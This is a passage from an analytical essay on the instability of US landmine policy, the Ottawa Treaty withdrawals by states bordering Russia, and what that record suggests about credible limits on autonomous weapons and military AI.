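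The identification is solid. Three weapons experts consulted by Bellingcat and four consulted by the Washington Post identified the objects as BLU-91/B mines, the anti-vehicle half of the Gator system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). In a note on the Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), an analyst points out a square fitting found only on the air-dropped version.

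How the mines got there is less certain, because the images came from Iranian state media or from a visitor under escort. The United States is the only country in the war known to own Gator. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, thought it unlikely but possible that Iran had planted real mines or copies for propaganda. They also saw a clear military purpose for the mines, because Iran was still firing missiles from mobile launchers hidden near such bases. Mines on the approaches would hinder the launchers and the heavy machinery needed to dig out bombed entrances.

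A week later, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, released photographs of F-16s carrying cluster bombs. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identified the bombs as Gator mine dispensers, but Army Recognition noted that they could also be a similar-looking bomb that attacks vehicles directly. The photographs make American use of the mines more plausible but do not prove it. If US forces did drop the mines, it would be their first confirmed use of scatterable mines since 1991.

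Iranian accounts of the harm differ. The state news agency reported at least one death, while another outlet, Tasnim, reported several. The BLU-91/B anti-tank mine reacts to the magnetic signature of a large vehicle, so a passer-by would not normally set it off. But it can explode when someone moves it, and it self-destructs without warning hours or days after landing, according to Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch in *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, a CBS News report.

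The 2022 policy covered only anti-personnel mines, so it would have forbidden the operation in Iran only if the bombs held some of those as well as anti-vehicle mines. Dropping a standard Gator bomb would have violated the policy, because 22 of its 94 mines are anti-personnel. Altman and colleagues report that the United States has at least tested dispensers holding only anti-vehicle mines.

Nobody has published an image of an anti-personnel mine from Kafari, but this is only weak evidence that there were none, because Lascaris saw just four mines. If those were a random sample from standard bombs, the chance that all four would be anti-vehicle is about one in three.

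The Pentagon could settle the question but has not. Central Command declined to comment to the Washington Post, CBS News and Altman and colleagues. Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth in a letter of 3 April, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), whether anti-personnel mines were among those used and whether US forces had warned civilians. The interim policy requires US forces to give an effective warning before dropping mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Senators including Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen repeated the question about anti-personnel mines in a U.S. Senate letter of 19 April, asking for answers by 4 May. Neither letter appears to have received a public reply.

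### Five members leave the treaty

While the United States was loosening its own rules, the Ottawa Treaty lost members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five are NATO members on or near Russia's border, and their parliaments had approved withdrawal by large majorities. They argued that Russia had made the region too dangerous for them to give up a weapon that their likely enemy kept. Russia never joined the treaty and has mined Ukraine on a huge scale.

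Under Article 20 of the treaty, a state that withdraws must notify the other members, the UN Security Council and the UN secretary-general, and explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months later or, if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, when the conflict ends. A government that fears a war can therefore leave before it starts, but not during it, when the government would most want mines. The five withdrawing states were at peace throughout their notice periods, and the last exit, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

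Leaving the treaty did not immediately give these states mines. Finland, for instance, had destroyed about a million under the treaty by the end of 2015. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reported that Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to produce new ones. Any mines they lay to defend themselves will be on their own territory.

Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch told the Washington Post that Hegseth's policy, together with Biden's transfers, "helps open the door to proliferation by other countries". Hegseth's memorandum cannot have caused these five withdrawals, since all the notices came months before it. The transfers preceded the notices and may have made leaving less embarrassing, but the governments gave Russia as their reason, and that seems a sufficient explanation.

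### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, even if it had given notice, the wartime clause would have kept it bound until the fighting stopped. Instead, it told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Global Rift reported that Canada, the UN and legal experts reject this because the treaty has no provision for suspension.

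A defender of Ukraine's position would have to rely on general treaty law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. A full-scale invasion is a fundamental change, but the drafters of the Ottawa Treaty foresaw war. They wrote a ban that applies "under any circumstances" and a clause that holds members to it while they are fighting. If an invasion were enough to suspend the treaty, that clause would have almost no effect.

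The suspension would not cover the American mines in any case, since Ukraine accepted them eight months before announcing it. The treaty has no court or inspectorate that could force Ukraine to comply, and its other members rely heavily on persuasion. Many of them are also arming Ukraine and have little wish to punish it.

### Members and casualties in Landmine Monitor 2026

The treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to Landmine Monitor's annual report, summarised in MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). It had 166 a year earlier, but five states have since left and Lebanon has joined. The report also found new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

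Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reported that at least 1,955 of them died. Civilians made up about 84 per cent of the casualties.

The withdrawals and the new US policy came too late to explain the rise in casualties. The earliest withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, and Hegseth signed his memorandum the same month. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, over 50 per cent more than the year before, as people returned to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. Together, the two countries, neither of which belongs to the treaty, accounted for half the world's total.

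## The lesson drawn for autonomous weapons and AI

Several organisations have drawn lessons for autonomous weapons or AI from the making of the Ottawa Treaty. Human Rights Watch (2022) treated it as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Because major military powers kept blocking proposals in consensus-based talks, it urged willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as they had over mines. The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026) draws its lesson from the campaigners who turned mines from a "military necessity" into a "humanitarian taboo". The Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, in *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, expects a harder fight this time, because autonomy is now built into sensors, drones and command networks, and few states want to prohibit what they see as the future of warfare.

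The argument from the American reversals is separate from these comparisons. In its general form it has four steps:

1. A president's successor can cancel executive policy alone.
2. The parties disagree about the weapon, so sooner or later some successor will.
3. Other states know this and discount the promise.
4. Only a treaty or a statute will therefore do.

### Presidents and parties

The landmine record strongly supports the claim about successors. The presidency changed party in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, and each time the new president replaced the landmine policy he had inherited, without needing a vote. Presidents have mostly become quicker to do so. Bush took 37 months from his inauguration, Obama 68, Trump 36, Biden 17, and Trump 10 in his second term.

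It is harder to show that party disagreement caused the reversals, because no president in this period handed over to another of his own party. Biden's transfers to Ukraine in 2024 also show that a policy can fail without a change of party. He breached his own policy 29 months after announcing it, because the war had made it hard to keep. The argument is stronger if it leaves out party and holds only that an executive policy lasts until the president who made it, or a successor, finds it too burdensome. This version casts more doubt on unilateral restraint, since the burden tends to grow in wartime, when the limit would matter most.

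Two of the five replacements, Obama's and Biden's, tightened the rules, so the ease of replacing executive policy has worked in both directions.

### Six years against eighteen

The table compares the five completed US policies with the five states that left the Ottawa Treaty. Each state's membership runs from the day the treaty took effect for it to the day its withdrawal took effect.

| US policy | Duration | Treaty member | Duration |
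|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1996–2004 | 7 years 9 months | Lithuania, 2003–2025 | 22 years 2 months |
| Bush, 2004–2014 | 10 years 7 months | Estonia, 2004–2025 | 21 years 2 months |
| Obama, 2014–2020 | 5 years 4 months | Latvia, 2006–2025 | 20 years |
| Trump, 2020–2022 | 2 years 5 months | Finland, 2012–2026 | 13 years 6 months |
| Biden, 2022–2025 | 3 years 5 months | Poland, 2013–2026 | 12 years 9 months |

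US landmine policies lasted about six years on average, while the five states that left the treaty had been members for an average of about eighteen. Even Poland's membership, the shortest of the five, lasted longer than Bush's policy, the longest of the US policies. These five are also the states the treaty failed to keep, and they made up about 3 per cent of its 166 members before they left.

But the comparison overstates the treaty's effect, because states choose whether to join. A government that expects to need mines is more likely to stay out, as the United States did because of Korea, and many states that joined gave up a weapon they had little use for. Their continued membership is weak evidence of how well a treaty would restrain a state that badly wanted to leave.

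The treaty held members that faced a serious threat much less well than the 3 per cent suggests, and those members are a fairer test. Eight members shared a land border with Russia, counting its exclave of Kaliningrad: Belarus, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Poland and Ukraine. Five have left and Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, so only Norway and Belarus, which is Russia's ally, still accept it in full.

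The treaty did slow the exits. The five governments that left had to win parliamentary votes and give six months' notice, whereas Hegseth's interim rules took effect the day he signed them.

American treaties and statutes have failed as well. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump withdrew it from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, both without a vote in Congress. Congress repealed its moratorium on using anti-personnel mines before it took effect. The export moratorium of 1992 did better, but it may not have stopped the transfers to Ukraine. So the last step of the argument claims too much. A treaty or statute is worth having because it usually makes a limit slower and more embarrassing to remove, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit will last.

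### Did rivals discount the promise?

The claim that rivals don't match American restraint because they expect it to be reversed has the least evidence behind it. Russia and China stayed outside the Ottawa Treaty under every US policy, strict or loose. They may have expected the strict policies not to last, or they may equally have wanted mines for their own reasons and would have ignored even a permanent American ban. Distinguishing these explanations would require a case in which a rival considered matching American restraint but held back because a later president might drop it, and there is no obvious one.

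One partial match came in December 1994, two years after Congress banned exports, when Russia announced a three-year moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines that were undetectable or did not self-destruct. The American ban was a statute, which fits the argument. But the UN General Assembly had called for such moratoria in the meantime, so it is unclear how much the American example contributed.

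The US did not ask Russia or China for anything in return in any of its landmine policies. The record is therefore a good test of whether a unilateral promise lasts, but not of whether a rival would have believed it.

### Credible commitment and the type shift problem

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is a theoretical study of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue from American self-interest, since a country that expected to end up at America's mercy might attack first. They call a commitment credible if adversaries believe that the United States will uphold it.

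In the standard models, a state has a fixed "type", meaning how much it would want to exploit overwhelming power. A restrained state can reveal its type by making a sacrifice that an aggressive state would refuse to make. Because the type never changes, the information remains accurate.

Governments change as voters replace presidents, presidents replace officials, and officials change their minds. A signal that would be credible from a fixed government may fail when the people in charge can change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Rivals may know that the present government is sincere and still know little about the government ten years from now.

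A presidential promise can be reversed within a few elections, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the party in power changes at half of all elections, and a new party reverses the policy 80 per cent of the time. The chance of reversal at each election is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, so the policy has a 60 per cent chance of surviving one election and a 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, chance of surviving three. If there is also a 10 per cent chance each term that the president who made the promise breaks it, as Biden did, the chance of surviving each term falls to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent, and the chance of surviving three falls to 0.54³, or about 16 per cent.

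If the limit is instead a statute, and a new governing party that wants to repeal it can get the repeal through Congress only half the time, the chance of reversal per election drops to 20 per cent. The chance of the limit surviving three elections rises to 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Actual US landmine policy has been less stable than the hypothetical executive policy. Between 2000 and 2024 the party in power changed at five of seven elections, and a new landmine policy followed each change.

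A second difficulty, the power shift problem, has no real parallel in the landmine case. AI might make the United States so much stronger that any penalty for breaking its word would seem trivial by comparison. American restraint on landmines lapsed even though they offered no such gain in power.

The two researchers then consider ways a state could back its word. A public promise "ties its hands" by putting its reputation at stake, which is roughly what the landmine policies did. But they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries. Spending money in advance to prove good faith works poorly, because an aggressive state would gladly do the same to avoid being attacked before it was ready. They consider it more promising for the United States to put down a deposit that it would forfeit if it broke its word.

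The strongest measure is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes the forbidden thing very difficult or impossible to do later. Destroying a stockpile comes close. Obama's ban on production would in time have had a similar effect, because a successor who wanted mines after the old ones expired would have needed money and time to build them, but the ban did not last long enough. The idea is much harder to apply to AI, since it would require systems that reliably refuse certain requests and a way for rivals to confirm that they do.

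Even so, Patell and Guest are less pessimistic than the type shift problem alone would suggest. A rival that doubts the United States could ever gain such an advantage needs less reassurance, and may need that reassurance only until it catches up. For such a rival, a promise with a 60 per cent chance of outlasting the next election has some value.

### What survived every reversal

One American limit that has lasted is Bush's February 2004 promise to stop using persistent mines by 2010. Trump kept that rule in 2020 and again in 2025. Obama and Biden limited the use of both persistent and non-persistent mines, and neither announced a return to persistent ones. The pledge is almost 23 years old and has survived four changes of party. It has lasted longer than any of the five lost treaty memberships did, and it goes further than Amended Protocol II requires.

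In other ways, American conduct has been steadier than American policy. *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024), published by the US research organisation CNA, noted that Washington had followed most of the treaty's terms through five administrations without ratifying it. The transfers to Ukraine nine months later weaken this point but do not refute it. Since 1997 the country has made no anti-personnel mines and its forces are known to have used hardly any, whichever policy was in force.

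On this reading, executive policy can hold for decades. It probably held in this case because the armed forces had non-persistent mines that did the same job and did not want the persistent ones back. If so, how long a limit lasts depends more on what the military has to give up than on the limit's legal form. The withdrawals from the mine ban treaty by countries bordering Russia also fit that pattern.

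### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is executive policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that, once switched on, choose and attack targets with no further human action. Read literally, that definition covers landmines, as Breaking Defense (2023) noted of broad definitions in general, but the directive excludes mines by name.

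Its central demand is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and a person need not control each shot. The more concrete duties are procedural:

- Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it.
- The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or ask the operator for more input.
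- If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must go through testing again.
- Three senior officials must approve a covered system before formal development, and three must approve it again before it reaches the forces.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the United States as the first country to publish such a detailed policy. The January 2023 version added design constraints and review requirements, but the group complained that it kept waivers and left key terms ambiguous. By then the original had lasted ten years and two changes of party in the White House, nearly as long as Bush's landmine policy, so executive policy does not always end with the administration that made it. But the directive sets out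 how the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons without banning any, so no president has had much reason to cancel it.

Congress has since required the Pentagon by law to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and disclose any waiver. These rules do not let Congress veto a change.

The directive's future is now in doubt. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth later in June to warn that a rapid update could endanger US troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the new text shortened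 testing or limited human judgment.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* observes that the yearly review puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. This makes technical sense, since a rule written for the AI of 2023 is already badly out of date. It also makes the type shift problem worse, because a foreign government would have to reassess the American position every year.

Some members of Congress want firmer rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported progress in a Senate committee, but passage was uncertain.

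### Two revoked AI policies and the Geneva talks

Two of Biden's broader AI policies lasted less time than any of the five landmine policies. Executive Order 14110, which among other things made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. NSPM-11 then replaced Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI after about 19 months.

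US administrations of both parties have also resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the Biden administration said it was "not the right time" to negotiate one and promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. By February 2026 even voluntary texts had become hard to agree on. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reported that the United States, China, Russia and Israel had refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit in Spain.

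The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva that September to consider a document that could lead to international rules. On 4 September, three diplomats told Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The convention works by consensus, so either country could block the text alone. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as Canada did for landmines in 1997, but the states that matter most would probably not join.

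### Where mines and AI differ

Autonomous weapons can change faster than landmines. The mines the United States holds in 2026 are the same ones it held in 1997, so a rule about them stays relevant for decades, but developers can alter an autonomous weapon with a software update. A treaty that defined the technology closely might be obsolete before it came into force, and one that required human control in general terms would leave states arguing over what that meant.

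A commercial AI company can set its own limits, independently of the president. Anthropic tried to do this by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). NSPM-11 later told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could cut off an AI system the military depends on. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the rejection of Anthropic's terms "a clear sign" that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, but the rejection is better evidence that the Pentagon will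 not let a supplier set them.

Inspectors can verify that mines are destroyed by counting them and watching soldiers blow them up, but a drone that waits for a human decision may look identical to one that does not. For powerful AI in general, Patell and Guest note that a rival would have to confirm both that the known systems lack the dangerous capability or would refuse to use it, and that no secret systems exist. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Compliance is uncertain even within the US government, so an executive policy can weaken without anyone rescinding it. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

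GAO found no evidence that the landmines the United States used in 1991 had any effect on the enemy. Autonomy is far more important to the Pentagon, which is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and wants it to begin work by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to the planners' memorandum of 30 November, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The United States failed to keep its promise on landmines, which it hardly used, and will presumably find it harder to keep one on autonomous weapons.

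That inference leaves out what other countries would do. No rival was going to start a war over American landmines, so the United States lost little when it loosened its rules. If a rival might respond to unrestrained American AI with an arms race or a preventive attack, as Patell and Guest fear, a president would have a selfish reason to keep the promise. The landmine analogy is least useful for judging whether that reason would outweigh the temptation to use the advantage.
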